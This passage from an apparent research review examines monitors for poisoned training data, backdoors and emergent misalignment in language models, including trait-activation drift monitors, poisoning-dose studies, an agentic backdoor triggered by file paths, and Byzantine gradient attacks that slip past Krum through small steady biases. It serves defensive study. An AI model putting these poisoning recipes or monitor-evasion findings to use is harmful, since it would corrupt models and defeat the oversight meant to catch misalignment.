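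$$s(x,z) = \sum_{\ell} \left(u_\ell^{x} \cdot u_\ell^{z}\right)\left(v_\ell^{x} \cdot v_\ell^{z}\right)$$

where $\ell$ runs over the weight matrices. This equals the inner product of the two approximated gradients, but the computer never has to rebuild them.

Reddy and colleagues scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by their average similarity to harmful answers from a model trained on the insecure code. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

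| Model | Before insecure-code fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |

The method works well on the corrupted Mistral model but only slightly better than chance on the corrupted Qwen model. Before fine-tuning, when a warning would be most useful, it hardly works on either model. It also needs harmful answers for comparison, and in this experiment those came from already misaligned models. It is therefore a way to investigate the cause of a problem already noticed.

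The same method did better as a filter for a broader problem, the loss of safety training during ordinary fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues used an unmodified model with 0.6 billion weights to score all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, against about 43,000 unsafe responses. They removed the highest-scoring fifth, trained models on the rest, and attacked them with GCG, which optimises a string of characters to make a model comply with harmful requests. The attack succeeded 37.0% of the time on Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data and 52.0% after removing a random fifth. On Llama 3.1 8B the respective figures were 7.0%, 11.7% and 9.7%.

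A gradient filter can help before training when the defender knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but it is far from precise. It removed 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests. When Reddy and colleagues removed 40% of the data before training Llama 3.2 1B, the benefit disappeared.

### Measuring the model at each checkpoint

A monitor can also measure how the model's activations change, without examining individual examples. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, persona vectors, developed at Anthropic in 2025. The method finds a direction in the activations that separates responses showing a trait from responses that don't, then tracks how far the model moves in that direction during fine-tuning.

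Some evidence suggests that such general traits are the right thing to measure. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified the internal feature that most strongly steered a model towards misalignment, and called it a "toxic persona". In the training documents, the feature responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, extended the idea to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions that embodied it and instructions that contradicted it, and recorded the average activations $\bar{h}^+$ and $\bar{h}^-$. The trait's direction $d$ and the model's drift at checkpoint $k$ are

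$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-}{\lVert \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^- \rVert}, \qquad \text{drift}_k = \left(\bar{h}^{(k)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}\right)\cdot d$$

where $\bar{h}^{(k)}$ is the average activation on 115 neutral prompts. Every 10 steps, the monitor turns the seven drifts into a prediction of how many of the model's answers are misaligned, and raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The monitor was tested on 36 fine-tuning runs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using datasets that had not been used to calibrate it. It missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of the 24 runs that crossed the 6% threshold, it raised an alarm at or before the checkpoint where the crossing occurred.

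"At or before" includes ties, and Kaplan summarises the result as internal and behavioural change appearing at about the same point. The lead time is therefore roughly zero, give or take about 10 steps because of the gap between readings. This is expected from the design, because calibration fits the drifts to the misaligned answers at the same checkpoint, not a later one. The monitor's main benefit is that it takes less compute than repeatedly generating answers and having another model judge them.

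Harmless fine-tuning can also cause a model to drift a lot. Two Llama runs drifted equally along the main direction, but 4.0% of answers were misaligned in one and 29.2% in the other. Only the full set of seven drifts could distinguish them. When Nghiem and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a small adapter, the size of the drift peaked by step 10 and no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. A backdoor would probably be even harder to detect, because the neutral prompts don't contain the trigger.

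A model's internals may give an earlier signal than its behaviour if they change abruptly first. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as a sudden "snap" in behaviour. It cites a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues, which reproduced the effect in a small, restricted setting, as the closest earlier work on how the misalignment develops during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that internal and behavioural transitions can happen at different times and that one can be more abrupt than the other, so a sharp internal change need not come first.

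Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before it answers, on medical advice with different proportions of harmful examples. The internal readings moved steadily as the proportion rose, but the answers did not change noticeably until the proportion reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models' answers also shifted steadily. An internal monitor could therefore raise an alarm while a model still passes an ordinary safety test. However, the experiment compared models trained on different data, so it doesn't show how many training steps of warning a monitor would give.

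Activations may be useful even before fine-tuning begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations on test questions to predict its alignment scores on the same questions after narrow fine-tuning. These predictions could help a developer choose which questions to ask at each checkpoint, but they don't show whether the training data are poisoned.

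An alarm that gives no advance warning can still be useful when the damage appears late in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models every 5 steps during 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. The last checkpoint before broad misalignment typically fell between steps 8 and 24. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so going back to that checkpoint would lose very little.

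### Cost, and the problem of pretraining

The methods differ in what they cost and in when they can be used:

| Method | When it runs | Extra compute | Main storage | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | During training | 13–41% more time on CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs | Last-layer gradients, recomputed every few epochs | None |
| Influence over training | After training | A gradient for every training example at every saved checkpoint | The checkpoints | Fine-tuning, 125 million weights |
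| Activation gradients | After a trial run, before the final one | The trial run, plus gradients in every layer | A short vector for each image and layer | None |
| GradSentry | Before fine-tuning | 20–50 milliseconds per example | One score per example | Fine-tuning, 6–9 billion weights |
| SimpleLoRIF | Before or after fine-tuning | About an hour on eight H100 processors for 939,343 examples | 64 numbers per weight matrix for each example | Fine-tuning, up to 32 billion weights |
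| Trait monitor | During fine-tuning | 115 prompts per checkpoint, plus 12 calibration runs per model | Seven numbers per checkpoint | Fine-tuning, up to 14 billion weights |

All the language-model experiments used fine-tuning, and Zhao and colleagues say that pretraining needs further investigation. Compute may not be the main obstacle. At 30 milliseconds each, GradSentry could score 100 million short examples in about 35 days on one processor, or in less than a day on 40. Longer, real documents would take more time, but the work is easy to divide between machines.

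A harder problem is that these methods start from a model that has already learned language. At the beginning of pretraining, the model being trained hasn't, so the developer would have to use an older model, whose gradients may differ. The trait monitor has the same problem because it takes its activation directions from a model that already follows instructions.

False alarms are also a much bigger problem at this scale. Even at GradSentry's lowest false positive rate, 0.06%, a clean dataset of 100 million documents would produce 60,000 flags. Adding the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed would raise the total by less than half a per cent. A developer could delete all the flagged documents without losing much data, but couldn't tell from the number of flags whether anyone had attacked the dataset. The false positive rate would probably be higher too, because a document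 of several hundred tokens has far more than 16 simple patterns in its gradient, and its entropy could be high whether or not it is poisoned.

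## Language models trained on poisoned data: when the backdoor appears

Several research groups have deliberately poisoned language models to learn how much poisoned data an attack needs. Some of them measured the backdoor repeatedly during training, so their results show when it appears and what else changes at the same time. None of these groups was testing monitors.

### A count, not a percentage

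In the largest of these experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. In each case they scattered 100, 250 or 500 of their gibberish documents at random through the data, and they trained each configuration with three random seeds.

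All the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents acquired the backdoor. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of their output by more than 200, four times the threshold for success. The attack failed with 100 documents. The larger models were trained on far more clean text but still acquired the backdoor. The table shows how small a share of the training data 250 documents made up. The last column and the shares for the two middle sizes were calculated.

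| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens poisoned | Average gap between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

Souly and colleagues also plotted attack success against the number of poisoned documents each model had seen. The curves for models of different sizes rose at about the same number, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. The point at which a model acquires the backdoor therefore depends mainly on that number, and it probably comes after the hundredth document, since 100 were too few.

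This gives a monitor more time than one might expect from the tiny percentages. In a 13-billion-parameter run with 250 poisoned documents, the model sees the hundredth after about 104 billion tokens, 40% of the way through training. A monitor that recognised only 5% of poisoned documents would have a 99% chance of flagging at least one of the first hundred. But the correct flags would be hard to distinguish from the false ones.

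Deleting whatever the monitor flags might work better. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 documents would leave 100, too few for this attack. The attacker could plant 625 so that 250 remained, but those documents would also have to survive the developer's ordinary data cleaning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could plant text through public discussion features on websites. It also introduces HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text survives web crawling and cleaning.

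The figure of 250 applies to backdoors that Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes as simple and as triggering low-stakes behaviour.

### How the poison is spread over batches

Souly and colleagues also tested different arrangements of poisoned data without training from scratch each time. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from halfway through its original run. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

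How often the poisoned batches appeared made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Packing more poison into each batch, however, raised that number. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so extra examples in the same update are partly wasted. Suppose that a backdoor takes 20 poisoned updates. With batches of 1,024 examples, the attacker would need about 2,000 poisoned examples at 10% density and about 10,000 at 50%. (The real gap was smaller, because the denser batches needed slightly fewer updates.)

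If the suggestion is right, scattering poisoned documents through a run uses them more efficiently than clustering them and also makes them harder to see in the average loss. A few hundred documents scattered through a long run almost always land in separate batches, so each one gets its own update. Souly and colleagues found the effect only when batches contained many poisoned examples, which they don't expect in a realistic attack.

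A backdoor can appear very quickly, though, when the poisoned examples are dense. In another test, the researchers trained three Pythia checkpoints, from early, middle and late in the original run, on batches of only poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, so a monitor that checks every ten steps could miss the whole transition.

At first, the model sometimes switched to German after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected most of these errors. The errors could make the backdoor easier to find before then, but a tester would still have to try a phrase close to the real trigger. The poisoned model's accuracy on eight standard benchmarks differed from the original's by at most one percentage point, so these tests gave almost no sign of the backdoor.

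### How sharply success rises in fine-tuning

The count also mattered more than the percentage when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They fitted a formula to the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ is the size of the whole dataset. It gives these values:

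| Poisoned examples | Success with 1,000 examples in total | Success with 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 49% |
| 40 | 85% | 84% |

Doubling the poison from 10 to 20 examples has a much greater effect than adding a hundred times as much data. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data could produce a different formula, so there is little reason to trust the exact one. The formula also compares separately trained models, not successive moments of one run.

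Adding clean data may still give a monitor more time to detect a backdoor as it forms. Suppose an attacker spreads 100 poisoned examples evenly through the dataset, and the backdoor forms between the tenth and the fortieth. With batches of 32, a run on 1,000 examples passes through that range in about nine steps, while a run on 100,000 takes about 940. A monitor that needs several readings to confirm a trend would have a chance of detecting the backdoor as it forms only in the 100,000-example run.

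The learning rate also affects when the backdoor appears. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on the language-switching backdoor, reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth as high. A lead time measured at one learning rate may therefore be wrong at another.

Benchmark scores were misleading in one of the Llama tests. The original model answered 95% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50% for the model fine-tuned on clean data and 75% for the model fine-tuned on data with 10% poison. A developer who treated falling scores as a sign of tampering would have suspected the clean model more than the poisoned one. Part of the drop occurred because the fine-tuned models often explained an answer instead of giving its letter.

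### Backdoors that appear only after pretraining

Souly and colleagues chose backdoors that cause gibberish or language switching partly because testers can measure them during pretraining. Testers can't measure many other backdoors that early. A model fresh from pretraining continues a harmful text with more harmful text whether or not it was poisoned, so a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests becomes measurable only after safety training has taught the model to refuse them.

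A test can also come too early because the model hasn't yet learned the format it will later work in. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by writing computer commands. The three stages were fine-tuning on example answers, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

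The backdoor made the agent run a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a string that doesn't occur in normal text. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up on a user's computer without the attacker doing anything further. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, averaged over three runs.

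| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, file path | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| 4 billion, file path | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| 4 billion, rare string | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes the attack look stronger than counting each attempt separately. The largest model with the file-path trigger had a final success rate of 50.9% per attempt, which is still very high for a command that gives an attacker control of the machine.

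The 30.2% after pretraining is an average of three models that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, so the middle one must have been at about 4%. Fine-tuning then brought all three above 83%. At the end of pretraining, even a tester who knew the trigger would have found very little in two of the models, although both already contained everything the attack needed. Hu and colleagues attribute the delay to the chat format, which the models first learned in fine-tuning.

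Lead time can be misleading here. For the two models with low scores, the backdoor began to work reliably only during fine-tuning, so an alarm on the last day of pretraining would have a positive lead time even though nearly all the poison would already be in the model. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 H200 processors, or about 1,730 processor-hours, while fine-tuning took about 62 processor-hours. Repeating the fine-tuning would take little compute but would leave the poison in place. For a delayed backdoor, the alarm has to come early in pretraining, however long the backdoor then stays inactive.

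A developer could look for such backdoors by fine-tuning a copy of a pretraining checkpoint on clean conversations and then testing it. On these figures, each test would add about 4% to the compute used for pretraining. The developer would still need to know the trigger or guess it closely. Hu and colleagues measured attack success only at the end of each stage, so their results don't show how early in pretraining such a test could work.

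Other measurements did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% across five benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. The finished agents never produced the attacker's command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks without the trigger.

This backdoor needed far more poison than the gibberish attack. With 250 documents, its success rate was zero at every model size tested. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, cutting the poison to a tenth lowered final success from 20.0% to 0.8%. A data filter that caught 90% of the poisoned documents might therefore have been enough against that trigger, although Hu and colleagues argue that a filter must catch nearly all of the poison because there is so little of it. They didn't test the same cut on the much stronger file-path trigger at that size.

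Hu and colleagues discuss defences but test none, and they report no losses or gradients for the poisoned documents. Loss might be less useful for detecting these documents than for detecting gibberish. The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated when to use the attacker's command, and most of their text should be about as predictable as other technical writing. The command was always the same, so its tokens probably became very easy to predict. Licence notices and other text repeated across the web would show a similarly low loss.

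### Later training that strengthens a backdoor

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning left attack success roughly unchanged or lowered it slightly, but it can also raise it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that teach a model to consult an outside tool controlled by the attacker. Attack success was at most 0.2% after fine-tuning. Clean reinforcement learning then raised it to 40–98% on inputs like those used in training and 13–30% on held-out tests.

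The attacker's tool gives correct answers, so the model earns more reward when it calls the tool than when it works alone, and training reinforces the calls. A model tested between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would almost certainly pass. During reinforcement learning, however, its transcripts should contain more and more calls to the same tool, and a developer could count them without looking at any gradients. When a language model was asked to judge whether something was wrong, only 4.5% of its alarms were correct, even after repeated improvements to its instructions.

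Clean examples can also help create a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on programming tests, all with an instruction that passing the test was the only goal. Under that instruction, the model then gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, similar to the rate before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 16% when only 20% of the data were cheating examples and the rest were clean examples with a normal instruction.

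They explain this with a regression model. In a simplified version, the strength of the bad behaviour is $w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{trigger}}$ when the trigger is present and $w_{\text{task}}$ when it is absent. Poisoned data alone require only that the sum equal 1, so the model can put all the weight on the task, with $w_{\text{task}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{trigger}} = 0$. The trigger then has no effect on other tasks. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trigger requires $w_{\text{task}} = 0$, so $w_{\text{trigger}}$ must be 1.

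A trial run on a suspicious batch alone could therefore look harmless, even though the full training mixture produces a backdoor. The model may also acquire the backdoor earlier or later depending on when it sees the contrasting clean examples, so the number of poisoned examples would not be enough to predict the timing. Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets built to show the effect, and it is unclear how often it would occur in ordinary training data.

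### What filters and anomaly detectors missed

Some poisoned data look harmless to a reader. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a language model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, and a variant of the attack made the preference depend on a trigger.

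The researchers tried 11 defences that work on the data. In the main tests, filters based on word frequencies or on a language model's judgement flagged at most 6% of the poisoned answers, about the share they would flag in clean data. This was true even when the judge received a full description of the attack. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the preference in some cases but did not reliably remove it. Four methods that look for unusual examples in a numerical representation of the text also failed.

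These results are weaker evidence about monitoring a training run than they seem. In the main tests, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so there were no clean examples for the poisoned ones to differ from. The numerical representations came from a separate text model, not the model in training, and none of the 11 defences used losses or gradients. The attack also depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this attack, though not the gibberish backdoor.

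Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used losses and gradients in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, which studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. Their attacker added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels on the two answers, so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. When the attacker chose the most influential examples, poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs of answers, was enough to make a 7-billion-parameter model noticeably more harmful.

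The backdoor grew at different speeds depending on the amount of poison. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's triggered answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Share of data poisoned | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.09 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 4.18 | 4.10 | 4.23 | 4.24 |

The backdoor was close to full strength by the first measurement when 4% of the examples were poisoned, but it was still growing after five epochs when 0.5% were. The lower rate would give a monitor more time but far fewer poisoned examples to find.

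The detectors were tested on data with 5% poison, which should have made detection easier. Removing the examples with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing those with the lowest loss caught about 60% of it when the attacker had selected influential examples, but did poorly when the examples were chosen at random or by their gradients. Even catching 60% would not have been enough, because the remaining poison would be about 2% of the original dataset, four times the share that had already worked.

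Pathmanathan and colleagues also grouped examples by their last-layer gradients at epochs 2, 3 and 4, following the idea behind EPIC, the image defence that drops isolated examples. The only groups made up mostly of poison contained one to five examples. Few other studies have directly tested for a gradient signal from poisoned language-model data at several points in training. They found no such signal, even though the backdoor was probably already strong.

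### The missing test in pretraining

None of these experiments tested a monitor of losses, gradients or activations during large-scale pretraining, and no such test appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

Some pretraining experiments have recorded part of what such a test would need. Halder and colleagues tested poisoned models and their clean counterparts at successive checkpoints, but only on clean text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) placed two backdoors in a single pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter model, alongside several unrelated experiments. It plots the loss throughout the run on three batches of text that the model never trained on, so the curves don't show how it learned the poison.

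*Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers deliberately put a small amount of poisoned data into its pretraining to find out whether the resulting behaviour survives later training. Such a run would also suit a test of monitoring, because the developers know exactly which documents are poisoned and what triggers the backdoor. At every checkpoint, they could measure the loss on those documents and on a sample of clean ones, and compare the losses with how often the attack succeeds.

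For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, the test would add only about 0.1% to the compute of the training run. Scoring the 250 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones, each about 1,000 tokens long, at 100 checkpoints would mean processing about 1 billion tokens. Scoring text takes roughly a third of the compute of training on it.

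## Dishonest participants in training: simulations and audits

When several machines train a model together, one of them can corrupt it without putting a single bad example into the data. It only has to send a false update. With data parallelism, each of $n$ machines computes a gradient $g_i$ from its own batch, and every copy of the model then takes the same step, based on the average:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

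A false gradient changes every copy of the model at the next averaging step. To keep it out, a monitor has to examine each gradient before the server combines them.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, 2017) proved that one dishonest machine can make the average gradient equal any vector $U$ it chooses, if it knows what the others are sending. It sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other gradients, where $n$ is the total number of machines. Researchers call such a machine Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything.

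Corruption spreads more slowly without a central server. Biswas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 16 nodes that exchanged adapters only with their neighbours. One node's adapter carried a backdoor that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger. When neighbours averaged this adapter into their own, they passed part of the backdoor on in the next round, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. On the worst-affected honest node, attack success stayed near the attack-free level for twelve rounds, so testing it in round 12 with the correct trigger would have revealed almost nothing. Attack success then climbed steeply and reached 78% by the end.

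### Comparing updates within one round

The early defences compare the gradients that arrive in the same round and limit the effect of unusual ones. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, where $f$ is the number of dishonest machines the defender allows for. It then uses only the gradient with the lowest score.

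Krum leaves out the distant gradients because two dishonest machines could otherwise work together to get a bad gradient selected. One would send an enormous gradient that pulls the average far from the honest gradients, and the other would send that average, which always has the smallest total squared distance to all the gradients. The proof for Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, where $n$ is the number of machines and $f$ is the number of dishonest ones, so tolerating one dishonest machine requires at least five machines in total.

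In an invented example, machines A to D are honest, E is dishonest, and the model has two weights. With $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. E tries a crude attack in one round and a subtle one in another.

| Machine | Gradient | Krum score, crude attack | Krum score, subtle attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| B | (1.2, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.06 |
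| D | (1.1, 0.4) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| E | (−9.1, 4.0) crude, (0.9, 0.3) subtle | 228 | 0.03 |

In the crude attack, E wants the average to be (−1.0, 1.0) and uses the formula to calculate what to send. Plain averaging would then push the first weight in the wrong direction. The coordinate-wise median gives (1.0, 0.3) and Krum picks A's gradient, (1.0, 0.2). Both are close to the honest average of (1.03, 0.25).

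Mathematicians are still working out how robust these rules are. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust at all. MultiKrum averages several low-scoring gradients instead of using only one, and practitioners already preferred it to Krum because it gave better results.

The rules can also reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a network on handwritten digits with 16 honest workers. Half of the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Krum and the coordinate-wise median reached only about 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they treated the gradients from rarer digits as outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues warn that the same could happen in language tasks,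 where gradients often include rare but very large values.

### A bias too small for one round

In the subtle attack, E's gradient lies well within the range of the honest ones. It has the lowest score of the five, so Krum uses the attacker's gradient for the whole step. The first weight then moves by 0.9 units instead of about 1.03, which is harmless if it happens only once. But E can push in the same direction at every step, so its deviations add up, whereas those of honest gradients vary in direction and largely cancel out.

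*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a known attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. Four of ten workers colluded to shift their gradients by 0.3 standard deviations of the honest gradients. Honest training reached 91.7% accuracy. Under attack, the coordinate-wise median reached 21.4%. Krum reached 22.4% with only three dishonest workers, a number it should have been able to tolerate.

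A better rule for single rounds would not solve this. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that ignores which worker sent which gradient can be left with an error that more training does not remove, even on simple problems with a single minimum. The error is at least proportional to the share of dishonest workers times the variance of the gradients. To avoid it, a method has to track each worker over time, so workers must keep the same identity. If different workers could be dishonest in each round, the proof would apply to every method.

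### Monitors that remember each worker

Safeguard SGD, the method of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, keeps a running total of each worker's gradients:

$$B_i = \sum_{k} \frac{g_{k,i}}{m_k}$$

where $g_{k,i}$ is the gradient of worker $i$ at step $k$ and $m_k$ is the number of workers still trusted at that step. The server looks for a worker whose total lies within a threshold of the totals of more than half of all the workers, and uses that total as the reference, $B_{\text{med}}$. It then removes every worker whose total is more than twice the threshold away. It does this over two windows, one epoch and six epochs long in the experiments. The threshold grows with the square root of the window length, because that is how fast honest totals drift apart by chance.

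The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Four of the ten workers were dishonest, except in the Krum column, where three were.

| Attack | Safeguard SGD | Coordinate-wise median | Krum | Attackers that Safeguard SGD caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.4 | All |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1 | 22.0 | 70.9 | All |
| Gradients from flipped labels | 92.4 | 31.9 | 83.5 | None |
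| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4 | 29.4 | 79.3 | None |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.7 | 92.1 | 21.6 | 24.5 | Between none and all |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 28.7 | None |

The flipped labels are the closest thing here to data poisoning. Four workers in ten computed their gradients from wrong labels, and Safeguard SGD never flagged them. Allen-Zhu and colleagues consider this acceptable because accuracy did not suffer. But a backdoor also leaves accuracy unchanged, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that a missed attack is harmless. Safeguard SGD also required a prior run of the task on an honest worker to set its thresholds.

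Karimireddy and colleagues moved the memory to the workers. Each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient:

$$m_{t} = (1-\beta)\, g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

With $\beta = 0.99$, the running average covers roughly the last 100 steps. If the gradients vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the running averages have a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Averaging doesn't shrink a constant bias of 0.1, which is a tenth of the noise in the individual gradients but larger than the noise in the running averages.

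The server combines the running averages by centred clipping. It starts from the previous round's result, shortens any vector that lies too far from it, and averages. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them dishonest, accuracy came very close to that of training without attackers. The method limits how much damage a dishonest worker can do, but it doesn't identify the worker or raise an alarm, so it has no lead time. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate and unsolved problem.

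*FLDetector* (2022) describes a monitor for federated learning that does name suspects. The server predicts what each client should send next, using a rule that *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) sets out in its review of the field:

$$\hat{g}_i^{\,t} = g_i^{\,t-1} + H^t\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})$$

Here $g_i^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update, $\theta_t$ is the shared weights, and $H^t$ is an estimate of how gradients change as the weights move. An honest client's update should stay fairly close to the prediction. The server averages the size of each client's prediction errors over recent rounds. If these scores fall into separate groups, it removes the clients in the group with the higher scores.

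*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that FLDetector often failed to identify the attackers when clients held different kinds of data, as hospitals or phones that train together normally would, because honest updates then also differ widely. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) also criticises existing detectors for flagging honest clients as malicious, especially when some attackers want to ruin the model and others want to change particular answers.

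FLDetector also needs several rounds of misbehaviour to detect a malicious client. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it cannot recognise the first malicious update from a previously honest client. The same paper proposes FLANDERS, which treats the clients' updates as a time series and looks for sudden anomalies. When a fifth of the clients were malicious, FLANDERS flagged all of them and no honest ones in all but one of the attacks tested. However, sudden changes are easier to detect, and a small, steady bias might not look anomalous in any round.

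### How long a small bias takes to show

Suppose a dishonest worker adds the same bias $d$ to its gradient at every step, while honest gradients scatter with standard deviation $s$ in that direction. After $T$ steps, the bias adds up to $dT$. The random deviations partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only $s\sqrt{T}$. A monitor that raises its alarm at $z$ standard deviations does so when

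$$dT > z s\sqrt{T}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad T > \left(\frac{zs}{d}\right)^2$$

With $d = 0.1s$ and $z = 5$, the alarm comes after 2,500 steps. With $d = 0.3s$ it comes after about 280.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues saw this pattern in their own run. One worker behaved honestly for half an epoch and then began shifting its gradients. Its distance from the reference then grew in proportion to the number of steps, while an honest worker's distance grew roughly with the square root of that number.

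By the time of the alarm, the accumulated bias is $dT = z^2 s^2 / d$, or $250s$ in the example with 2,500 steps. Because $d$ is in the denominator, a weaker bias accumulates to a larger total before the alarm. Halving $d$ quadruples the time to the alarm and doubles the accumulated bias.

This matters for lead time. Assume, for simplicity, that a backdoor works once the accumulated push reaches $100s$, no matter how slowly the attacker gets there. With $z = 5$:

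| Bias per step | Alarm at step | Backdoor works from step | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5$s$ | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.25$s$ | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.1$s$ | 2,500 | 1,000 | −1,500 |
| 0.05$s$ | 10,000 | 2,000 | −8,000 |

The monitor detects fast attacks early and slow ones late. The figure of $100s$ is invented, and the honest workers' updates may undo part of a slow push, which would help the defender. But the ordering holds for any fixed amount of push that clean training doesn't undo.

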